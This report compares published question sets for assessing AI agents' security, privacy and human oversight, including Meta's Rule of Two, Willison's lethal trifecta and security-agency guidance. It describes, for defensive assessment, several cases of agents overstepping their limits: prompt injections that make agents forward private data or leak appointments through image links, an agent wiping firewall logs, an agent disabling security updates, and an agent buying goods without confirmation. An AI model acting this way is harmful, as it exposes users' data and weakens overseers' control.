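# Question Sets for Assessing the Security, Privacy and Oversight of AI Agents

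## What AI agents are and what a question set can do

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. Businesses use agents to handle support requests, update customer records and fill in forms, and individuals use them to shop and book travel. Before an organisation gives an agent such work, someone has to find out what the agent can reach, who could misuse it and how people would notice a problem and step in. Civil society groups, regulators, security agencies and companies have published lists of questions for this purpose. This report calls them all question sets, though some are published as checklists, assessment lists, toolkits or questionnaires. An assessor can use a question set to find gaps and record claims under a named person, but has to check by other means whether those claims are true.

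### From suggesting a flight to booking it

When given a destination, a chatbot suggests routes, while an AI agent finds the cheapest flight, books it, fills in the traveller's passport details and emails the boarding pass. This comparison comes from Joshi's *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (2025), an article by a fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil society organisation. The traveller can ignore a bad suggestion, but may not discover a bad booking until it appears on a bank statement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, applies the same distinction to harm, which chatbots often cause when a person acts on their output but agents can cause directly.

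"Agent" has no agreed definition, and Staufer and colleagues do not try to settle on one. To be included in their index, a product had to meet four conditions. It works through most of a task without continuous input from the user. It pursues a complex goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own from a general request. It can change things in its environment, so it needs write access to a computer and a choice of tools. It can also handle loosely worded instructions across a range of related tasks.

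Of these, write access probably matters most to an assessor. A system that only reads a flight database can mislead the traveller, but if it can also submit the airline's booking form, it can spend the traveller's money. A single product may work both with and without write access. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts independently on websites in the same chat window, so users may not anticipate which request will set off a real transaction.

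### The parts and the parties

An agent is easier to assess when it is divided into five parts. The model, usually a large language model, interprets the request and picks the next step. The tools are the programs and services it can call, such as the airline's website, an email account or a payment system. Memory holds what the agent keeps between steps or sessions, such as a seat preference or a passport number. Permissions are what the agent's accounts and credentials technically allow it to read or change. Instructions are the goals and limits that the developer, the adopter and the user supply in words. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, lists nearly the same parts and adds the outside data sources from which the agent reads.

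Instructions and permissions are easy to confuse. "Never spend more than $500" is an instruction, which the model will usually follow. A payment card with a $500 limit is a permission, and the limit applies whatever the model does. If a supplier answers a question about limits by quoting an instruction, the assessor learns how the agent is meant to behave but still doesn't know how much it can spend.

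Several parties share responsibility for an AI agent. Suppose a company buys a booking agent for its staff. The developer built the agent or the model inside it. The supplier, which may also be the developer, sold the agent to the company. The company is the adopter (many laws and papers say "deployer"), and the employee who types in a destination is the user. The agent can also affect people who never use it, such as a colleague whose passport scan is in the inbox it searches. Staufer and colleagues examined HubSpot Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, and concluded that the finished agent is a joint product. The platform's provider cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model, so an assessor who questions only one of them should expect an incomplete answer.

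### Terms that recur

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. It works because the user's request and the contents of a web page or email all reach the model as text, and the model may follow the wrong part. An attacker who can get the agent to read their text doesn't need a password. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the flight example, a hotel's page might contain an instruction, invisible to people, to forward the passport scan.

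Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The agencies give the counter-example of a calendar bot that can access everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Least privilege limits what an attacker can gain from an injection but does not prevent one.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent, for instance, works on a hosted virtual computer whose command terminal has limited network access. Isolation can't be complete if the agent's task depends on outside systems, as when it has to reach an airline to book a flight.

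A log is a stored record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and results. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs. They illustrate the risk with an invented scenario in which an insider tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, approve, correct or stop what an agent does. One is the approval point, a step at which the agent must wait for a person's consent. Approval points are hard to place because having too few lets the agent do things nobody wanted, but Joshi notes that having one at every step removes most of the reason for using an agent.

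### One question in four forms

Published question sets differ a good deal in form, which affects what an assessor can learn. The question "Can the agent be stopped?" is a fair test case for this effect.

Joshi asks developers six open questions and wants them to answer in public. The question on control covers whether users have an adequate chance to assess, pause or override the agent's actions, how developers decide which actions need approval, and how reliably their systems enforce that rule. To answer it properly, a developer has to explain a mechanism, and outsiders can compare that explanation with those of competitors or hold the developer to it later. However, developers do not have to reply. When Staufer and colleagues gave the companies in their index four weeks to correct its entries, they received substantive comments for only 4 of the 30 agents. From public material, they found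 a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but no documented stop option for four that run autonomously. These findings cover only what is documented, so they may miss stop functions that exist and include some that do not work.

A yes/no checklist takes less effort to answer. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), written by advisers to the European Commission, includes a question on whether the organisation ensured "a 'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". A "no" identifies a missing control, but a "yes" leaves unclear what the organisation can stop. Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms the only option is to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The owner of such a platform could give the same answer as someone who can halt a single booking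 halfway through. The 2019 pilot version included a follow-up question on whether the procedure aborts the process entirely, aborts it in part, or hands control to a person, but the final list unfortunately omits it.

Other questionnaires are used to sort projects by risk and decide how much scrutiny each should get. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, and is mandatory for federal automated decision systems covered by a government directive. The answers add up to a score that places the project on one of four impact levels, and the level determines the safeguards the department must put in place.

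This tool gives points for being able to stop the system. In Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases, the department answered that people could override the system's decisions, which earned two mitigation points, and that it would log the overrides, which earned one more. The tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score if the mitigation score reaches 80 per cent of its maximum, and nothing otherwise. (The pay assistant's raw score of 54 became 46, which fits the deduction.) A working override therefore affects the result only if its points help the project reach 80 per cent, and a project without one can still get there with enough other safeguards. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which is cautious on a mitigation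 question but makes the project look safer than anyone has shown it to be on a risk question.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition of US healthcare organisations, sorts systems without using points. It has four impact classes, based partly on who is in control. In the medium class, people review every output and must have a clear means of override, while the critical class includes systems that make autonomous or nearly autonomous decisions affecting patients' lives. Because the ability to intervene helps decide the class, a hospital cannot make up for its absence with good paperwork elsewhere, though someone still has to judge whether people can really override the system.

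An adopter can also send the supplier a questionnaire before signing a contract. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) is only for suppliers whose products have generative AI features that the customer cannot turn off or disable at the root. The customer therefore learns whether it could do without the AI altogether, which is useful to know and which the other forms tend to skip. It does not learn how to halt a task in progress. For an agent, the adopter would want the supplier to describe how an administrator stops one running task, what happens to steps already under way, and which credentials stay active afterwards. The supplier knows the product best, and the adopter can write its answers into the contract. But the supplier also wants the sale, and it cannot know which permissions the adopter will grant after installation.

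None of these forms of the question involves pressing the stop button. An assessor who starts a harmless task in a sandbox, stops it and checks what keeps running will learn things they could not learn from any wording of the question.

### Older lists and their assumptions

The EU expert group first published an assessment list in its ethics guidelines of April 2019, tested it with companies in the second half of that year, partly through fifty in-depth interviews, and issued the final version in July 2020. The list covers seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. Organisations use it to assess themselves, and the experts do not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the requirements. The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, a guide to the online version, likewise describes the results as the organisation's own view of itself, useful only for finding areas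 to improve.

The 2020 list in turn refers to data protection impact assessments, an older exercise from privacy law. In these, an organisation examines whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate to the purpose, and what safeguards the risks require. Supplier questionnaires developed from security reviews. American universities have had a shared one since 2016, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), and EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced a version with new and updated questions on AI and privacy. The University of Massachusetts (UMass) system requires the HECVAT from every supplier with an AI product.

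These older instruments still cover many of the relevant issues. But they were mostly designed for systems that produce an answer for somebody to use, and some of their assumptions fail when the system itself acts.

One assumption is that the thing to examine is a decision. Canada's directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The pay assistant fits this description because it advises staff, who make the decisions, and takes no action itself. The expert group's question on logging also concerns the system's decisions or recommendations. But a booking agent may make a good decision ("fly on Tuesday") and still cause harm in a step along the way, such as typing a passport number into the wrong website, which a log of recommendations would not record.

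Agents also change when controls are needed. Joshi cites a report that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, bought a dozen eggs for a total of $31 without asking, when its user had asked it only to find the nearby shop with the cheapest eggs. OpenAI had said that the agent required confirmation from the user. A stop button would have done little good, since the user had no reason to press it until the purchase was complete. The controls that matter for such actions are an approval point beforehand and some way to undo the action afterwards.

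The 2020 list's examples of attacks are also dated. They cover manipulated training data, inputs that fool a classifier, and attempts to infer a model's parameters, but omit prompt injection. A careful team could raise it under the list's general question about possible forms of attack, but a team that worked only from the examples would study the training data and overlook the emails an agent reads.

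Access rules built for people check what the user may do, but an agent often acts with its own permissions. A junior employee may therefore get it to do something that the employee could not do alone. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the resulting log entries can look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the action.

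Finally, an assessment describes a system at one moment. The Canadian rules allow for this by requiring departments to review a published assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Such a change to conventional software usually requires a project, a budget and a new release. But an adopter can change an agent's scope in an afternoon by connecting it to one more tool, and the people who filled in the questionnaire may never hear about it.

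## Describing the agent and deciding how closely to examine it

The assessor starts by writing a description, usually about a page long, of what the agent is for and what it can do. Without this record, an adopter can't tell whether the agent's scope has changed. The description also helps the assessor decide how closely to examine the agent, since one that looks up meeting rooms needs less scrutiny than one that can change the payroll.

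### Whether the task needs an agent

Many tasks need a language model but not an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, distinguish five levels according to how much of a program the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | The whole program |
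| Router | Which of several prepared paths to take | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The program itself, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing, on this scale |

A company that wants to send complaints to the right department needs a router. A multi-step agent would add new ways to fail without providing anything else the company wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents for low-risk tasks, which rules out some other uses early on.

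The levels are convenient for recording autonomy, but they measure control over the program, not the consequences of its actions. A multi-step agent that reads a calendar is on the same level as one that pays invoices, so an assessor who set the depth of review by level alone would examine both equally closely.

### What to write down

The table below describes two invented assistants that work for the same employee.

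| | Calendar assistant | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tells her when she is free and what is coming up | Summarises her inbox and answers routine messages |
| Tools | Calendar service | Email and calendar services |
| Data read | Her appointments, with titles and notes | The same, plus all her mail |
| Possible actions | None beyond answering her | Sends email from her address |
| Reversibility | Nothing to reverse | She cannot reliably recall a sent email |
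| Outside content | Text in invitations from other people | Every message that arrives |
| Autonomy | Multi-step, but starts only when she asks | Multi-step, and starts whenever mail arrives |
| People affected | Her and the people in her appointments | The same, plus everyone who writes to her or gets a reply |

The list of tools is easy to fill in but gives an assessor fairly little information. Several search products do much the same job, while one connection to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit code, as Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech. The assessor should list the actions the agent can take separately and judge how reversible each one is. An email account may let an agent both archive messages, which the user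 can undo, and delete them permanently.

It also helps to record whose account the agent uses and whom it acts for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses, warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised.

Outside content is probably the entry people most often get wrong. Most calendar services accept invitations from strangers, so the calendar assistant can read titles and notes written by strangers, even though it seems to read only the employee's own data.

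### A quick screen for dangerous combinations

The fastest way to decide how closely to examine an agent is to check for three properties that together let an attacker do serious damage through prompt injection. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known version of this check in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) followed four months later and credits his version as an inspiration.

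| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | [B] Can access sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out | [C] Can change state or communicate externally |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | No autonomous operation without a new session; at a minimum, human approval or another reliable check |

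Willison is concerned with data theft, whereas Meta also wants to prevent forced actions and disruption to systems. To "change state" is to alter something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. Suppose an agent reads customers' messages and can delete rows from a company database, but cannot send anything out. It does not have the full trifecta because the data cannot leave, but it still fails the Rule of Two because a customer's message could cause it to delete the records.

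Meta applies the rule within a session, the period during which the model keeps the same material in its working context. An agent may have any two of the properties, and it may switch to a different pair partway through a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path. Meta's example is an agent that browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

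Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that has all three properties. A spam message could instruct it to forward the private contents of the inbox to the attacker. The developer can remove [A] by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, remove [B] by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data, or restrict [C] by letting it send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first fix looks weaker than Meta suggests, because an attacker may take over a trusted sender's account, and trusted senders forward messages that strangers wrote.

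Meta's way of counting is also ambiguous. Its hypothetical travel assistant reads the web, holds private information and makes bookings, yet Meta classes it as [AB] because a person confirms every action. One could equally describe the same design as a supervised [ABC] agent. "It satisfies the Rule of Two" can therefore mean either that the agent cannot act or that an employee, who may be tired, has to click "confirm". If a supplier makes this claim, the assessor should find out which is meant.

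Willison raised a different objection in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", but he replied that this pair can do harm even without private data. He seems right, since a web agent with no access to confidential data can still post abuse or submit a thousand false orders. Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and that it does not protect against ordinary mistakes by the agent. A pass therefore rules out the worst injection attacks but few other risks.

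### Mapping capabilities to risks and controls

Khoo and colleagues offer a slower and much broader method, the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, for organisations with a central team that reviews many agents. The developers of each agent declare which of 13 capabilities it has, such as code execution, business transactions and official communication. A draft register links these capabilities, along with the agent's components and design, to 46 risks. Each risk has a source, a type of failure (the agent performs badly, somebody manipulates it, or a tool breaks) and a resulting harm.

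The team then scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The organisation sets a threshold for each score in advance. A risk that reaches both thresholds is "relevant", and the team must address it. The register lists controls for each risk. Level 0 controls are compulsory, teams should adopt or adapt level 1 controls, and level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems. Afterwards someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

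Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents. One researches questions on the web and writes reports. They score prompt injection through malicious websites at 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, against thresholds of 3 and 4, so the team has to deal with it. In all, 38 risks apply to this agent, 10 are relevant, and these call for 17 controls. The other agent builds simple web apps for people who can't program. Here 48 risks apply and 25 are relevant. (The first of those figures is larger than the whole printed register, so the counts may come from a different version and are best read as illustrations.)

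Some of the gap between the two agents in the number of relevant risks comes from the company's choice of a lower likelihood threshold for the app builder, 3 instead of 4, so the number is not a measure of danger. The scores also depend on where the agent works. Khoo and colleagues give accidental deletion of databases an impact of only 3 because the app builder deploys to a staging environment, a test copy that no customer uses. If the company later connected the agent to live systems, that score would be too low. The framework has not yet been evaluated empirically, as Khoo and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows whether teams that follow it have fewer incidents.

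### Checking the deployment context, affordances and permissions

An adopter can also start with where the agent will work. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Their main concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does, with consequences up to human extinction. Because researchers disagree about which model capabilities would make this possible, the report concentrates on three things outside the model that people can decide now.

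The deployment context is the system's intended use and its setting. For example, a military system that helps select targets is high-stakes, while one that transcribes archive documents is not, even though they share a setting. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions limit what the system may do with its affordances, so an agent may be allowed to read posts on a social media site but not publish any.

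Their checklist starts with the context. The assessor decides whether it is high-stakes, works out how the agent could fail and whether a failure could spread to connected systems, and considers whether to reject the deployment because the remaining risks outweigh the benefits. Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes. They would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards. The assessor then reviews each of the agent's affordances and permissions, withholds any that the task doesn't need, and considers what undesirable behaviour each remaining one makes possible and how to narrow it. The checklist also covers a more speculative worry, that the agent could manipulate users into granting it more access.

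Stix and colleagues demonstrate the process on an assistant that summarises and answers email. It has access to email, a calendar, the internet and the user's files, and may read, send and delete messages and download attachments. They assume a low-stakes inbox. They immediately remove internet access, which the assistant doesn't need to answer an email, and permission to delete messages, because archiving them also tidies the inbox.

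The user then narrows the assistant's remaining access. The assistant could attach any file on the computer to a message, so the user might limit it to one folder, approve each email before it goes out, or attach files by hand. It could reveal private appointments, so the user might let it see only whether a time is free or busy. Limiting it to the current thread might reduce the risk of leaking one correspondent's information to another. Attachments could contain malware, so the user might block downloads or allow only less risky types, such as PDFs. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise when the risks change, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one.

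They explicitly leave prompt injection out of the example, which affects some of the advice. A PDF may be less likely than a program to infect the computer, but it can contain instructions for the agent, just as an email can.

### Two assistants, three results

The calendar assistant passes both versions of the quick screen if it displays only plain text, with no links or images, but its description doesn't say whether it does. It reads private data, and strangers can put text in front of it through invitations. Even a "read-only" assistant can have the third property, external communication, because Willison counts loading an image or offering the user a link. A malicious invitation might tell the assistant to include in its answer an image whose web address contains the employee's appointments. When her screen loads the image, the request sends those details to the attacker's server.

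Under the Singapore framework, the review would continue even then, because risks from the agent's components and design apply to every agent. The register also covers false statements and leaks between users' sessions. Neither version of the quick screen covers the case where the employee misses a court hearing because the assistant wrongly told her she was free, with no attacker involved.

Under the loss-of-control checklist, the result depends on whose calendar it is. Stix and colleagues regard an inbox as higher-stakes if a leak would endanger somebody's life or well-being, and the same reasoning should apply to the calendar of a caseworker who visits people in hiding. They suggest a free-or-busy view, which is especially useful here because it removes the titles and notes, and with them most of the private data and nearly all the text that strangers can write. However, the employee can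 then no longer ask the agent whom she is meeting at three o'clock.

The difference between the methods matters more for the email assistant, because it affects whether the assistant may send replies without approval. The assistant has all three properties under either version of the quick screen. Willison would avoid the combination, while Meta would require review by a person or another reliable check before messages are sent.

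The Singapore framework gives teams more discretion. If the assistant writes to outsiders on the company's behalf, it gains the official communication capability, which adds two risks to the register: misleading people about who wrote a message, and making promises the company cannot keep. This is a small addition for such a large change in what the agent can do, so the scores have to reflect most of the difference between the two assistants. The controls include human approval for messages on sensitive matters and filters that detect prompt injection. A team could adopt both and still let the assistant send all other replies without approval. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of such filters because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through. He considers a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. Khoo and colleagues concede that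 filters trained on old attacks may miss new ones.

A user could also complete the loss-of-control checklist and still let the assistant send email unattended. In the run-through, approval before sending is only one of several remedies for the file problem, and a user with a low-stakes inbox could choose the restricted folder instead. The checklist does catch problems that the quick screen misses. For example, approving every outgoing email doesn't protect the inbox if the assistant can still delete messages.

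It therefore makes sense to remove unnecessary access first, since this takes little effort and changes the answers to all the other questions. The quick screen comes next. If the agent still has all three properties, it should be supervised no matter how many other controls are in place. The full capability register is probably worth the effort mainly for agents that can act on something important, or for organisations with so many agents that they need to compare them.

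### Whether to refuse full autonomy

All three methods help an adopter make an agent acceptable, but they also allow the adopter to reject it. Mitchell and colleagues argue for a general refusal of fully autonomous agents, the top level of their scale. They reviewed research papers, industry surveys, product material and news reports to consider how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people hand over control. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code could reach third parties in ways that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify this risk, and prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some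 control.

In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for keeping people in charge of decisions that could end in nuclear war, but much weaker evidence for keeping them in charge of an agent that writes code in a sandbox.

The argument also depends on what "fully autonomous" means, which the paper defines in two ways. In its table of levels, the model creates and executes new code. Elsewhere, the agent does so "beyond predefined constraints". The table's definition would cover ordinary coding agents, including the hypothetical app builder in the Singapore framework, and a ban on all of those would be hard to defend on the paper's evidence. The narrower definition is easier to accept because it leaves out agents that stay within their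 constraints. For example, if a sandbox blocks network access, code that the model writes inside it can't reach the network unless the sandbox fails. The Singapore register makes it compulsory to run agent-written code in isolation, with network access off by default.

The hopes people have for full autonomy have little bearing on whether a company should let an assistant send email. Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters hope full autonomy will compensate for human error, help explain human intelligence or bring large economic gains. A more relevant alternative is to let autonomy grow as evidence accumulates. Khoo and colleagues describe a related proposal by Engin and Hand (2025) to track an AI system's decision authority, autonomy and accountability, and to add controls when it crosses certain thresholds. Khoo and colleagues think the thresholds would be hard to measure and calibrate,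 and note that nobody has tested the approach empirically.

An adopter can learn a good deal about the assistant's everyday mistakes from a thousand uneventful replies, but almost nothing about how it would respond to an attacker who hasn't tried yet. Meta's rule is meant to hold only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, and a clean record at one company would not meet that condition. On present evidence, granting autonomy gradually looks reasonable for actions that people can undo and outsiders can't influence, but it is much harder to justify for the email assistant.

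Suppliers may also give an agent more autonomy before the adopter has decided whether to allow it. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic changed the default on three of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which its coding agent, Claude Code, stops less often for approval. An adopter whose description says "asks before running commands" would need to check the settings to see whether that is still true.

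## Choosing a question set

After finishing the description, the assessor must decide which questions to ask. No published set suits every agent, and most of the recent ones consist of recommendations, which the assessor must first turn into questions.

### Readers, authors and legal force

A good question set may be of little help to readers it wasn't written for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also attract companies that worry about an agent going out of control. The agencies say only that its ten practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A company that wants to buy a booking agent would get more from the *Model AI Governance Framework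 for Agentic AI* (2026) by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

Authors also tend to ask about what they know. Security agencies concentrate on attackers, while privacy regulators start from personal data. Inside Global Tech lists French, British and Spanish privacy regulators that have published on agents. Companies that sell AI have an interest in where the responsibility falls. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), which OpenAI published in 2023, calls for baseline responsibilities for the model's developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and the user. This division is reasonable, but OpenAI is itself a model developer and would be unlikely to propose that developers carry all the responsibility.

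Most sets have no legal force, but Canada's mandatory impact assessment is an exception. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners includes a disclaimer that it is not legal advice and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. An adopter can make a supplier's answers to a voluntary set binding by writing them into the contract. IMDA suggests that contracts cover security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection.

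The table below compares eight sets by topic. "Yes" means that a set includes a specific question or recommendation on the topic, not just a mention of it. For Shavit and colleagues and for NIST, NSA and CISA, the marks are based on the headline practices.

| Question set | Main users and status | Security | Privacy | Human oversight | Responsibility | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
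| Joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate and partners (2026) | Developers, suppliers and adopters; voluntary | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Agent governance framework, IMDA (2026) | Adopters; voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Incident practices, NIST, NSA and CISA (2026) | AI labs; voluntary | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Governance practices, Shavit and colleagues (2023) | Developers, suppliers and users; discussion paper | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
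| Assessment list, High-Level Expert Group on AI (2020) | Organisations assessing their own systems; voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Federal departments; mandatory for covered systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents Rule of Two, Meta (2025) | Developers; voluntary | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Lethal trifecta, Willison (2025) | Anyone who connects tools to an agent; voluntary | Yes | – | – | – | – |

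The joint guidance has no mark for privacy because the agencies treat sensitive data as something to keep from attackers. They don't ask whether an agent should handle personal data, for what purpose, or for how long. Meta and Willison also mention private data only as something an attacker might reach. IMDA, by contrast, wants organisations to explain how an agent collects, stores and uses people's data, and to obtain consent where necessary.

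Only the two instruments that predate today's agents include questions about effects on society. Shavit and colleagues discuss job losses and companies racing to adopt agents, but say these problems will probably need other rules. IMDA describes how pricing agents at rival companies might converge on higher prices without anyone telling them to collude, yet its recommendations cover only the organisation and its users. If an agent will set prices or take over the work of a whole team, the assessor should add some questions from the two older instruments.

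### The joint guidance from six security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners, including the NSA and CISA, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. They argue that organisations should manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because an agent is still an IT system with many of the usual weaknesses.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

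- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent too much access, or from somebody stealing its identity. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's access to payments.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from poor choices at set-up. For example, a system may check the agent's permissions once at start-up and then rely on the stored result, even after circumstances change.
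- **Behaviour risks** arise when the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent whose task is to keep a system running might disable security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent may accept another's false output as true and pass it on.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can work out what caused an action, as when several agents each contribute to approving a payment and keep separate logs.

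These categories are useful for checking a supplier's account of its own security. For example, a supplier that discusses only hackers has not addressed the disabled updates, which can happen without an attacker.

The advice contains more than a hundred recommended practices in four stages, and the agencies name the main audience for each. At the design stage, developers should give every agent its own cryptographic identity and build in points where people can interrupt it. During development, developers and suppliers should test the agent against attacks, restrict it to an approved list of tools, and keep a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well. At deployment, suppliers and adopters should give the agent little access and autonomy at first, extend them only as evaluations justify, and configure the agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. In operation, suppliers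 and adopters should monitor tool calls and internal processes as well as final outputs, and issue credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed.

An adopter can therefore turn most of the design and development advice into questions for the supplier, and most of the rest into questions for itself. Some of the later advice applies to both. For instance, the adopter decides how much access to grant, but can't grant it gradually if the product offers only full access or none.

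Appendix A lists 18 prerequisites for implementing agents. Nearly all are good practice for any software, such as strong authentication, encryption, credentials that expire when a job ends, checks on third-party components, and an incident plan that the organisation regularly tests. One is harder to meet than it looks, because it requires that the owner "fully understands" every component and any outside processes it may trigger. Few adopters could honestly claim this about a large language model, so an assessor should probably apply the requirement to the tools and connections around the model.

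The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives, including dropping a low-value process altogether. An adopter that took the first recommendation literally would have to reject the email assistant from the previous section without further questions, because an inbox almost always contains something sensitive.

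It isn't clear how literally the agencies mean to limit agents to low-risk tasks. Their conclusion recommends "beginning with" such tasks, which implies that others may follow. They also give advice on approving high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them, and they don't define "low-risk". The most sensible reading is probably that low-risk use is the default until standards and test methods improve, and that anyone who goes beyond it should be able to explain why.

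### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced the first version of the IMDA framework on 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance that recommends measures. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with an update on 5 June. The framework is separate from GovTech's capability register, to which IMDA refers readers for a fuller list of controls.

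The first of the framework's four parts covers whether a task suits an agent and how to limit the damage the agent could do. IMDA lists factors that make a failure more serious, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, and factors that make one more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to outside systems. An assessor can use these factors to decide what counts as "low-risk", a term the joint guidance does not fully define.

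In the part on accountability, IMDA asks the organisation to divide duties among its leaders, product teams, security staff and users, settle responsibilities with outside suppliers, and choose which actions need a person's approval. The technical part covers controls, testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. IMDA generally prefers blocking a tool to instructing the agent not to use it. The last part covers users, who should know what the agent can do and whom to contact when it fails. Staff should also keep enough skill to do essential work without it.

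Version 1.5 keeps these four parts but takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies. Some of the changes would alter an assessment:

- The use of an outside party's agent is now a risk factor in itself, because the adopter can see and control less of it. The complexity of the whole system is another new factor.
- There is a new discussion of how several agents can fail together, for instance by interpreting the same request differently.
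- To detect reviewers who approve everything, IMDA suggests measuring how often they override the agent and how long they take to decide.
- Organisations should define in advance which changes trigger a new review, such as a new model or a modified tool.
- The list of responsible parties now separates companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build the finished product.

An assessor who used the January version should at least go back and ask which changes to the agent would trigger a new review.

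The new version also adds 15 case studies, and in most of them companies describe their own agents. These are helpful illustrations, but the practices they describe don't always match the framework's advice. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, reports running 26 agents internally on a system optimised to have access to as much information as possible, which is hard to reconcile with IMDA's recommendation of least privilege. If a supplier claims to follow the Singapore framework, the assessor should ask which recommendations it follows.

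### OpenAI, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance

Shavit and colleagues wrote their paper when agents could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They propose seven practices: checking that the agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some, setting its default behaviour, making its activity legible to people, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable, and keeping the ability to interrupt it. For each practice, they list open questions that would need answers before it could become a standard. The paper therefore works poorly as a checklist, but it helps readers identify which of a supplier's confident answers to examine more closely.

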